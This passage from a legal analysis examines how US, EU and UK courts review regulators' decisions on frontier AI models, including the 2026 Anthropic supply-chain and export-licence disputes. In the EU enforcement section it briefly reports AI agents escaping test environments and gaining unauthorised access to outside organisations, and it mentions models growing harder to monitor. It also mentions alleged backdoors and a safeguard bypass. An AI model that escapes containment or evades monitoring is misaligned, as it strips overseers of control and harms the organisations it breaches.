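Outsiders have sometimes overturned approvals, as with the weedkiller dicamba. Monsanto sold seeds for soybeans and cotton that could survive dicamba, so farmers could spray it over growing crops. But it can turn to vapour and drift onto other fields, where it damages ordinary soybeans, vegetables and trees. Network for Public Health Law's *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* recounts that in 2016 the EPA conditionally approved this spraying for two years. By one university estimate, drift damaged about 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 2017. In October 2018, the EPA extended the approval for two more years, with tighter instructions for use.

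Farming and environmental groups sued. In *Nat'l Family Farm Coalition v. USEPA* (2020), a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the approval. Judge William Fletcher, writing for the panel, found that the EPA had "substantially understated the risks that it acknowledged", as quoted by Courthouse News. The agency underestimated how much dicamba farmers were spraying. It claimed not to know whether official complaints overstated or understated the damage, although the record clearly showed that many farmers never complained. It also called the damage "potential" and "alleged" without estimating its size.

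The EPA had also entirely ignored the risk that farmers might buy the resistant seeds just to protect themselves from their neighbours' spraying, which would reduce competition, and the disputes over drift that were dividing farming communities. The most relevant omission for an AI regulator concerned the instructions for use, which limited spraying to certain wind speeds and times of day. The EPA had assumed that these instructions would work, despite evidence in the record that even careful farmers struggled to follow them.

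Approvals of frontier models will often depend on similar conditions. A regulator might approve a model with strong hacking skills on condition that business customers use it only to test their own systems. If earlier customers had regularly broken that condition, then before imposing it again the regulator would have to estimate how often customers would comply and explain why the model was acceptable at that rate of compliance.

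The Ninth Circuit declined to leave the approval in force while the EPA reconsidered. It ruled in June, when many farmers had already planted resistant seeds, and the EPA allowed them to use up existing stocks of dicamba until the end of July. That October the EPA approved dicamba again, for five years. In February 2024 a federal judge in Arizona cancelled that approval too, because the EPA had not given the public the notice and chance to comment required by pesticide law. The EPA took comments on a new proposal in 2025 and approved dicamba once more in February 2026, for two growing seasons and with further restrictions.

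The lawsuits changed the conditions and repeatedly interrupted sales, but the EPA kept reaching the same decision. The second *Chenery* case followed the same pattern, except that in the EPA's case the earlier mistakes harmed people outside the company.

### Reactors and a missing waste store

Nuclear licensing shows what can happen when many approvals depend on one assumption. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assume that a permanent waste store would not leak. By 2010 the government was abandoning its only planned site, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The NRC still concluded that a permanent store would be available "when necessary", and that reactor sites could safely hold spent fuel for 60 years after a reactor's licence expired. It relied on these findings whenever it licensed a reactor or renewed a licence.

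New York and other states sued, along with environmental groups and a Native American community living beside a reactor. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit cancelled the findings. Federal law required the NRC to study the environmental effects of its licences, and the NRC had not examined what would happen if nobody ever built a permanent store. It had also dismissed the risk of leaks from storage pools, largely because past leaks had done little harm. It had dismissed the risk of fires because they were unlikely, without examining how bad one would be. The applicants had to prove that their reactors were safe, but the NRC was responsible for the environmental study, so the applicants' evidence could not replace it.

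In August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing final licences that relied on the findings. The halt lasted two years and affected companies that had done nothing wrong. During that time, the NRC studied storage for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for a further century, and indefinitely, which it had previously left out.

The states sued again, partly because the new study assumed that someone would keep looking after the waste forever. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld the study. The judges accepted that the assumption was uncertain, but the NRC had acknowledged this and explained why it thought a complete loss of control was unlikely. The NRC still had no solution to the waste problem and had only examined what would follow if nobody found one.

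Suppose an AI regulator approved ten models on the assumption that developers could withdraw a model if it proved dangerous. If a court found that the regulator had never considered what would happen if they could not withdraw one, all ten approvals would be in doubt. The regulator would be wise to consider what would happen if any assumption it planned to reuse proved false, even if it thought that unlikely.

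### Who can challenge an approval?

A refused applicant can almost always sue, and others may also be able to challenge the refusal. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), the Supreme Court held that shops that would have sold a refused e-cigarette could do so. The tobacco statute provides for challenges to refusals in the appeals courts but does not mention approvals, so opponents of an approval would have to rely on the APA's general right to sue.

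They would also need to show a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). In 2016 and 2021, the FDA had relaxed its conditions for mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies. Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued, although they neither prescribed nor used the drug.

The doctors said they might have to treat women with complications against their consciences, but the Court replied that federal law already let them refuse. They also argued that such patients would take up their time. The Court thought the link between the FDA's changes and any particular doctor too speculative, and said that otherwise doctors could challenge almost any safety decision that might send them more patients. The groups had spent money opposing the FDA's changes, but the Court held that an organisation cannot gain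 standing by doing so.

All nine justices agreed that the case had to end there, so they never considered whether the FDA's reasons were good enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh accepted that perhaps nobody could bring such a challenge. If so, he wrote, opponents should take their objections to the President, the FDA or Congress.

The challengers in the dicamba and nuclear waste cases had stronger claims because the danger was close to them. Drifting dicamba threatened some farmers' crops, and New York had reactors and spent fuel within its borders. But a nearby danger may not be enough if the statute limits who may go to court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected challenges to a licence for a waste site in Texas because neither the state nor a local landowner had become a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding. Texas had sent comments, but that did not make it a party.

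Most people at risk from a frontier model would struggle to show that they in particular were likely to be harmed. A hospital could fear that criminals would use the model to attack its computers, but so could thousands of others. The D.C. Circuit has required challengers who rely on future risk to show both a substantial increase in the risk and a substantial probability of harm. A hospital that criminals had already attacked with an earlier version would have a better case. A rival developer could point to lost sales, but a court might find that a safety statute was not meant to protect its profits.

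The difficulty is greatest for the worst dangers. Under reasoning like that in *Ethyl*, a regulator could refuse a model because of a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would help someone start a pandemic. If the regulator approved the model despite that chance, probably nobody could show an injury likely enough to give them the right to sue.

This gives the regulator's lawyers a reason to prefer approval, since a refusal has an obvious and well-funded opponent. But the regulator may not approve more models as a result. The FDA faced the same imbalance with e-cigarettes and still refused nearly all of them. The applicants bore the burden of proof, and public pressure over teenage vaping was strong. That pressure can change, however. In May 2026 the FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, a decision that one of its own memos later cast doubt on, according to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette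 authorization* (2026). Companies it refused may now be the most likely to use that memo in court, to argue that the FDA held them to a higher standard.

Health groups have kept suing over the FDA's general policies. In July 2026 paediatricians, public health groups and parents challenged a policy that lets some e-cigarettes onto the market without the full review (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). The parents could be important to the case because the health groups cannot establish standing just by spending money to oppose the policy. A company that sells flavoured liquids wants to join the case to defend the policy, and warns that a loss could push its products off the shelves (Law360, *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*).

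The imbalance would probably affect the quality of an AI regulator's explanations more than the number of models it approved. The regulator would explain its refusals carefully because it would expect a lawsuit, but it could come to explain its approvals less thoroughly. Congress could counter this by creating an independent appeals board inside the agency. The Constitution's standing rules bind federal courts but not agencies, so Congress could let outside researchers challenge an approval before the board without proving that the model was likely to injure them.

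## European and British law on reasons and precaution

The European Union has no approval regime for frontier models either. But since August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to press a developer to take a model off the market by threatening a large fine. EU courts would review such a decision under rules they have developed mostly in cases about food, medicines and chemicals. The UK has no statute on frontier models, and its general law on giving reasons is looser.

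### Reasons in the EU treaties

In the United States the duty to give reasons comes from a statute and court decisions, but the EU has written it into its treaties. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires every legal act to state its reasons. This duty covers legislation as well as individual decisions, which is why EU laws open with long numbered explanations called recitals. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights establishes a right to good administration, which includes a hearing, access to one's file and reasons for decisions.

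The explanation must give the person affected enough information to decide whether to sue, and give a court enough to review the decision. It need not discuss every fact. EU judges treat a missing explanation as a different defect from a wrong one, and they can raise the missing explanation even if nobody has complained about it.

In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), a dispute over a recruitment competition, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an institution must normally give its reasons together with its decision. If it gave none, it cannot fix the omission by supplying them in court, though its lawyers may expand on a reason the decision already gave. The EU also has a close equivalent of *Chenery*. In 2000, in a case about funding for film distributors, the Court of Justice set aside a lower court's judgment because that court had replaced the Commission's reasoning with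 its own. A developer challenging a regulator's late reasons would be in much the same position in the EU courts as in the US courts.

### Experts who may not have known the subject

EU law goes further than US law on how an authority must gather its evidence. In the leading case, the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope and asked for an exemption from customs duty. Scientific instruments were exempt if no European company made an equivalent. The Commission consulted a group of experts from the member states and decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent.

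In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice declared that decision invalid. Because the Commission needed wide discretion over such technical questions, the court considered procedural guarantees all the more important. According to a case summary on Lexploria, a legal database, these guarantees include a duty "to examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case". The Commission could not show that its experts knew enough about the sciences in which the university would use the microscope. It had neither let the university explain its needs nor explained why the Philips model was equivalent.

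The customs rules had not given the university a right to be heard, so the court added one. US courts have not been able to add procedural rights in this way since *Vermont Yankee*. Judge Bazelon had argued unsuccessfully that US courts should police the procedure instead of the science, and something close to his approach became EU law.

An AI regulator in Europe would therefore need evaluators who understood the specific danger. If software engineers alone judged how far a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer could rely on the Munich case. This is a concern for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Office can also draw on a panel of independent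 scientists that the Commission appointed in June 2026.

### A ban before the proof

Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. One of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, belonged to the same family as drugs used in human medicine. Pfizer was the only company in the world that made it, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case.

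Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish evidence did not justify a ban, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned the drug that December. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Council withdrew four antibiotics from the list of permitted additives, effective July 1999 at the latest.

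In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld an EU ban on using the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. It relied on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before it is proven. The court held that independent scientists must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. Their evidence need not be conclusive, but a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. Political institutions then decide how much risk is acceptable, although they may not insist on zero. They may reject their scientific committee's conclusion if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the committee's.

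The court found that the Council met this last condition because it relied on parts of the committee's own opinion and on reports by other expert bodies. The court also rejected Pfizer's complaint that the Council's reasons were inadequate, according to an abstract by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

On the same day, the court was more lenient in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which concerned another of the four antibiotics. The institutions had not asked the committee about that drug, and the court accepted this as an exceptional case. If such exceptions became common, the requirement of a risk assessment would have little effect.

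Later decisions suggest that it does mean something. In November 2002 the same court cancelled the withdrawal of several slimming drugs because the Commission had no new data about them. Experts had only changed the criteria they used to judge whether the drugs worked. A US agency would have found such a withdrawal easier to defend under *FCC v. Fox*.

A court can also use the precautionary principle to cancel an approval. In 2007 the court cancelled the EU's authorisation of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the Commission had overlooked studies of a possible link with Parkinson's disease. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, describes the principle as an "inner limit" on the EU institutions' discretion as well as a justification for using it. Sweden brought the paraquat case, and member states can challenge an EU act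 without showing any injury of their own. At least 27 governments could therefore sue over a reckless EU approval, whereas a similar approval in the United States might leave nobody with standing to contest it.

*Pfizer* resembles *Ethyl*, the leaded petrol case, but EU courts apply precaution as a general principle across health and environmental law rather than relying on the wording of one statute. An EU authority does not have to meet the test that OSHA's benzene limit failed, but it cannot rely on conjecture.

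No EU court has decided whether the precautionary principle applies to general-purpose AI. It probably would apply to biological or cyber risks to health and safety. The fear that models might escape human control is harder to dismiss as conjecture than it was before 2026, when agents from two companies broke into outside organisations.

### The Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act calls the models it regulates "general-purpose AI models". Its strictest duties fall on developers of the most capable ones, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out four main powers:

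- **Information.** Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request documents and other information, and must state its legal basis and purpose.
- **Evaluation.** Under *Article 92*, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, either because the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including source code, but must give reasons.
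- **Mitigation.** Under *Article 93*, it can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
- **Removal.** The same article lets it request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 101, a developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left these powers unchanged.

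The powers apply to models that a company has placed or is placing on the EU market. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but they do not need permission to release it. Most developers of these models have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) comes closest to providing for a block before release. In an emergency, the European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it initially finds that a developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. A developer would probably object that the Act itself authorised the Commission only to write detailed procedures. The objection is serious because the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms put the equivalent power in the legislation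 itself.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request a recall where "necessary and appropriate", but does not say what it must find first. EU courts would narrow this discretion by applying the principle of proportionality, which requires an authority to choose the least burdensome measure that achieves its aim. The EPA's asbestos ban failed a similar test. If the Commission recalled a model because criminals had misused it, the Commission would have to explain why stricter checks on customers would not have been enough.

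Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and give access to the file on request. This access does not cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so a developer might not see drafts in which the scientists disagreed. For other measures, the Act applies a rule from EU product law, under which the Commission must state the exact grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, give the company at least ten working days to respond.

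Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act. A developer would have about two months to ask the General Court to annul a decision, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts can raise or lower a fine, but they can only uphold or annul a recall. Suing does not by itself suspend the decision. Pfizer asked for a suspension in 1999 and was refused, so virginiamycin stayed off the market for the three years before Pfizer lost the case.

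### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission still regards informal talks with developers as its first tool, but the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

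Two incidents have dominated this early enforcement. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* from Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

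By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not announced a fine or a recall. Formal proceedings could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts them outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. The Commission would have a stronger case if it asked whether the developer's risk assessment for a model already on sale had taken the escape into account. An EU court would decide for itself what the exemption covers, as a US court would after *Loper Bright*.

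### When British law requires reasons

English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one for particular decisions, and courts add one where fairness requires it. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving mandatory life sentences why he had set their minimum terms. Soon afterwards the High Court held that a university funding body did not have to give reasons for a dental institute's low research rating, because it was a matter of academic judgement.

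An official who rejects expert advice is more likely to owe an explanation. Councillors in Dover approved more than 500 homes in protected countryside after their planning officers had recommended far fewer. In 2017 the Supreme Court agreed that the permission was invalid because the councillors had not adequately explained their decision. Regulations required reasons in that case, but the court indicated that the common law could have required them too. A British AI regulator that approved a model against its evaluators' advice would therefore probably have to explain why, even if its statute did not mention reasons.

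The leading case on reasons given after a decision is *Ermakov* (1996). Westminster council refused to house a man who had left his home in Greece, saying it was not satisfied that his family had suffered the harassment he described. After he sued, a housing officer swore that she had assumed his account was true but thought he could reasonably have stayed. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this new reason. Officials may clarify their reasons in court, or correct a slip such as a missing word, but they may not replace one reason with another.

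Later judges have applied *Ermakov* most strictly where a statute requires an authority to give reasons with its decision. In other cases they consider whether the new reasons are consistent with the original ones and whether an official seems to have written them for the lawsuit. This makes British law somewhat more flexible than *Chenery*, though the housing officer's evidence would have failed in either country.

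British law has no general precautionary principle. In the 1990s, parents in London asked the government to limit electromagnetic fields from a new power cable because they feared childhood leukaemia. The courts held that ministers were free to wait for better evidence. Ministers must now consider precaution when they make environmental policy, but that duty would not cover most risks from AI.

British judges also look less closely at scientific decisions. They traditionally ask whether a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, and in 2016 the Court of Appeal held that a judge had been too quick to call the Environment Agency's science on salmon fishing irrational. The EU test of "manifest error" sounds similarly deferential, but EU judges can apply it much more strictly. In 2005 the Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had wrongly blocked a merger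 between two packaging companies. The Commission had predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for machines that make plastic bottles. The court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support such a prediction. This standard is close to *State Farm*, and the case is a useful precedent for AI because large mergers in the EU also need approval in advance.

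US and English law differ most when an authority has made a mistake. US courts rarely overlook a flawed exercise of judgement, as the *Calcutt* banking case showed. Since 2015, English courts have generally had to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been much the same without the mistake. If a regulator refused to approve a model after misreading one of several damaging test results, an English court might well let the refusal stand, while a US court would probably require the regulator to reconsider.

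## The first US decisions against frontier models, 2026

In 2026 the US government twice took formal action against models made by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In March the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, excluded Claude from its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department imposed an export-licence requirement that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its newest models worldwide. Neither department acted under an approval regime. The supply-chain exclusion has led to two conflicting court rulings. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, and the APA's test of an agency's reasons does not apply to it.

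### From contract dispute to security risk

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The defence department accepted those terms for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

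That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for AI. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the second would have treated the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

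The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and added, "This decision is final."

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, produced the supporting analysis afterwards, in a memo dated the next working day, Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4.

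Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert sensitive military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a similar risk from "any person". Both require a written determination that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one there and one in a federal trial court in California.

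### The four-page memo

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Michael's four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale.

The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The administrative record did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a model running on military systems. To update Claude, Anthropic had to train a new model and hand it over. The department and its cloud providers tested that model before using it.

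The record did not discuss this testing or explain why it would miss a hidden defect. An AI regulator could easily make the same omission. If it refused to approve a model because the developer might have hidden something, even though its own evaluators had found nothing wrong, it would have to explain why their tests could not rule that out.

The memo also did not discuss less intrusive measures. Hegseth had declared that none were reasonably available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered any. The statute required him to tell Congress which measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not include this. One obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude. In court, the department's lawyers argued that those rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor.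 Lin replied that the memo did not mention this concern and that the rules appeared to cover subcontractors.

This case resembles the airbag case, in which NHTSA ignored an alternative that its own rule recognised. The statute here was stricter, because Congress had told Hegseth to answer in writing the question he ignored. If Congress wanted an AI regulator to consider limited release before refusing a model, a similar clause would make it much easier to prove in court that the regulator had not done so.

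Lin found another procedural error. The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had done it instead. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the department had not changed the regulation. It had also let him assess how dangerous the other side was in a negotiation he was part of.

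### A changing account of the danger

On March 17 Michael told the court in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he filed another declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were warning that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

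These shifts are weaker evidence of pretext than Lin suggested. The memo had mentioned drift and hidden backdoors as well as sabotage during operations, so the government was partly abandoning one stated reason and keeping another. The *Chenery* rule allows an agency to give up a bad reason, though not to add a new one. A court should then ask whether the remaining reason could support the decision by itself.

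Lin thought it could not. Many technology suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The remaining reason was the department's distrust of Anthropic, which the memo based largely on the company's public statements, citing an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

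The timing is more convincing evidence of pretext. Apart from a contractor's background report, which contained no evidence of the claimed risks, every document the government used to justify the designation came after Hegseth's announcement. Nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before then.

### Evidence from outside the record

Lin also admitted two items that were not in the record. One was an email about a new draft of the contract, which Michael had sent to Amodei on March 4, the day after the determination. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here," two days after he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin admitted the email under the exception for bad faith, after finding that the record already contained significant evidence of pretext.

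The other was a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector work, explaining how the company delivers models to the military and who tests them. Lin used it as technical background, not as proof that the department had made the wrong choice. The government had weak grounds to object, because it relied on the same statement's account of the testing and had added to the record both of Michael's declarations, which he wrote after the decision.

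The government argued that Anthropic should have sent its technical evidence to the department instead of the court. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had not known the basis for the decision until after it sued. A regulator that wants to limit a developer to the evidence in the record must first let the developer add to it.

One of the government's exhibits was a news article, cited by Michael, about an internal memo in which Amodei had accused the department of lying. The government's own index dated the article March 4, so it could not have influenced the determination, which was signed on March 3.

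Lin wrote that her ruling under the APA did not depend on either item from outside the administrative record. She did not need an exception to consider them for the constitutional claims, because courts in her circuit do not limit those claims to the record. A developer that suspects a regulator's motives therefore has good reason to add a constitutional claim to its APA case.

### The government's defence

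The government's lawyers made three main arguments against the APA claims, each based on established law. The first was that predicting supply chain risks fell within the department's special expertise, so the court should be at its most deferential. This argument has some merit, because nobody can prove in advance that a supplier will commit sabotage, and *Baltimore Gas* requires courts to defer to predictions of that kind. Lin accepted that the government was owed deference but found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would act covertly. The company had openly insisted on its terms. One employee had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Amodei had then confirmed that the company had no objection.

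The government's lawyers also argued that any procedural mistakes were harmless, since there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". Lin rejected this because Hegseth's determination to act on the information he had did not show what he would have done with better information. The government's argument would also let officials follow less procedure the more firmly they had made up their minds in advance.

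Finally, they cited *Biden v. Texas* for the principle that an official may prefer an outcome before the formal process begins. Lin agreed that a closed mind alone does not invalidate a decision. But in that case the department had spent about six weeks on a question it had already studied once, whereas Michael had written the factual case in one working day, on the instructions of a superior who had publicly announced the result. An AI regulator would have the same problem if, before the evaluators had reported, its head posted that a model would never get approval.

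Lin decided to vacate the designation and issue a permanent injunction. The government had asked her to send the designation back but leave it in force. She refused because she had found both substantive and procedural errors, and because the government had not shown that five months without the designation had done any harm.

### The other statute

On April 8, by contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while they considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they accepted Anthropic was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm". But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

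The hearing in May suggested that the government did not need its claim about a real-time kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said the court could forget about the kill switch because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department could stop dealing with a supplier it did not trust.

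On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Katsas found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude presented a risk the statute covered. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

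Most of the disagreement between the two courts comes from the statutes. The 2018 Act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority gave these verbs their neutral dictionary meanings, which don't require a supplier to have a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that this reading confuses open licensing terms with hostile interference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson took the same view in her dissent. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts.

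Henderson had the better reading. On the majority's view, any supplier that builds a limit into its software and says so presents a national security risk if the department dislikes the limit. Every developer of a frontier model trains it to refuse some requests, so the designation could apply to all of them.

The courts also interpreted some of the same facts differently. One of the refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using an ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She considered it a customer-service issue, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority considered it evidence that the company's restrictions could interfere with the government's work. Katsas also gave more weight than Lin to the danger from updates. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit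 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he wrote that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". It would need new versions, and Anthropic would shape each one.

The majority was least convincing on less intrusive measures. It reasoned that Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining each possible use of Claude by each contractor. That is a sensible reason, but Lin had not found it in the record before her. Unless Hegseth gave it somewhere in the D.C. Circuit's record, the majority was supplying a reason the agency had not given, which *Chenery* does not allow.

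The majority was also more forgiving about procedure. The 2018 Act normally requires notice before an exclusion, but Hegseth had skipped this step by claiming urgency, even though, as Anthropic pointed out, the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, let the company respond, and refused to reconsider in June. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge". But an official who has publicly called his decision final is probably less open to argument than one who has not yet decided. If other courts follow this approach, an AI regulator could stop a model first and hear the developer afterwards, with little risk of losing in court for that reason.

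Neither ruling is likely to be final. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand for now. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court will agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

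### How far the rulings reach

Both cases concerned what the government buys. A customer may reject a product for reasons that would be improper for a regulator, and Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. In her view, its actions were unlawful because they went far beyond that choice. A regulator's refusal to approve a model would go further still, because it would keep the model from every customer. The D.C. Circuit's deference to the military in wartime would be a poor guide to such a case.

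Lin's ruling also has limits as a precedent. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The ruling rests on several independent grounds, including that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before acting, so an appeals court could uphold the result on free speech alone without addressing the quality of the memo. The facts were also unusual, since most regulators will not announce their conclusions on social media before anyone has written the analysis.

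The D.C. Circuit rejected the free speech claim because it thought Hegseth had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy of AI regulation. A developer applying for approval could face the same difficulty in separating its views from its conduct. If it publicly criticized a proposed condition and refused to accept it, the regulator could lawfully rely on the refusal but not on the criticism. The regulator should state in its written decision which of the two it relied on.

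### Export licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on June 12. It targeted two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including inside the United States. The government was reacting to a reported way of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for all users in response, but said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

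The department did not publish the letter or its reasons, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to infer the likely legal basis from press reports. It correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had often used these "is informed" letters to stop chip companies from supplying specific customers in China, but never to cut off so many people. The models had not been subject to export controls before.

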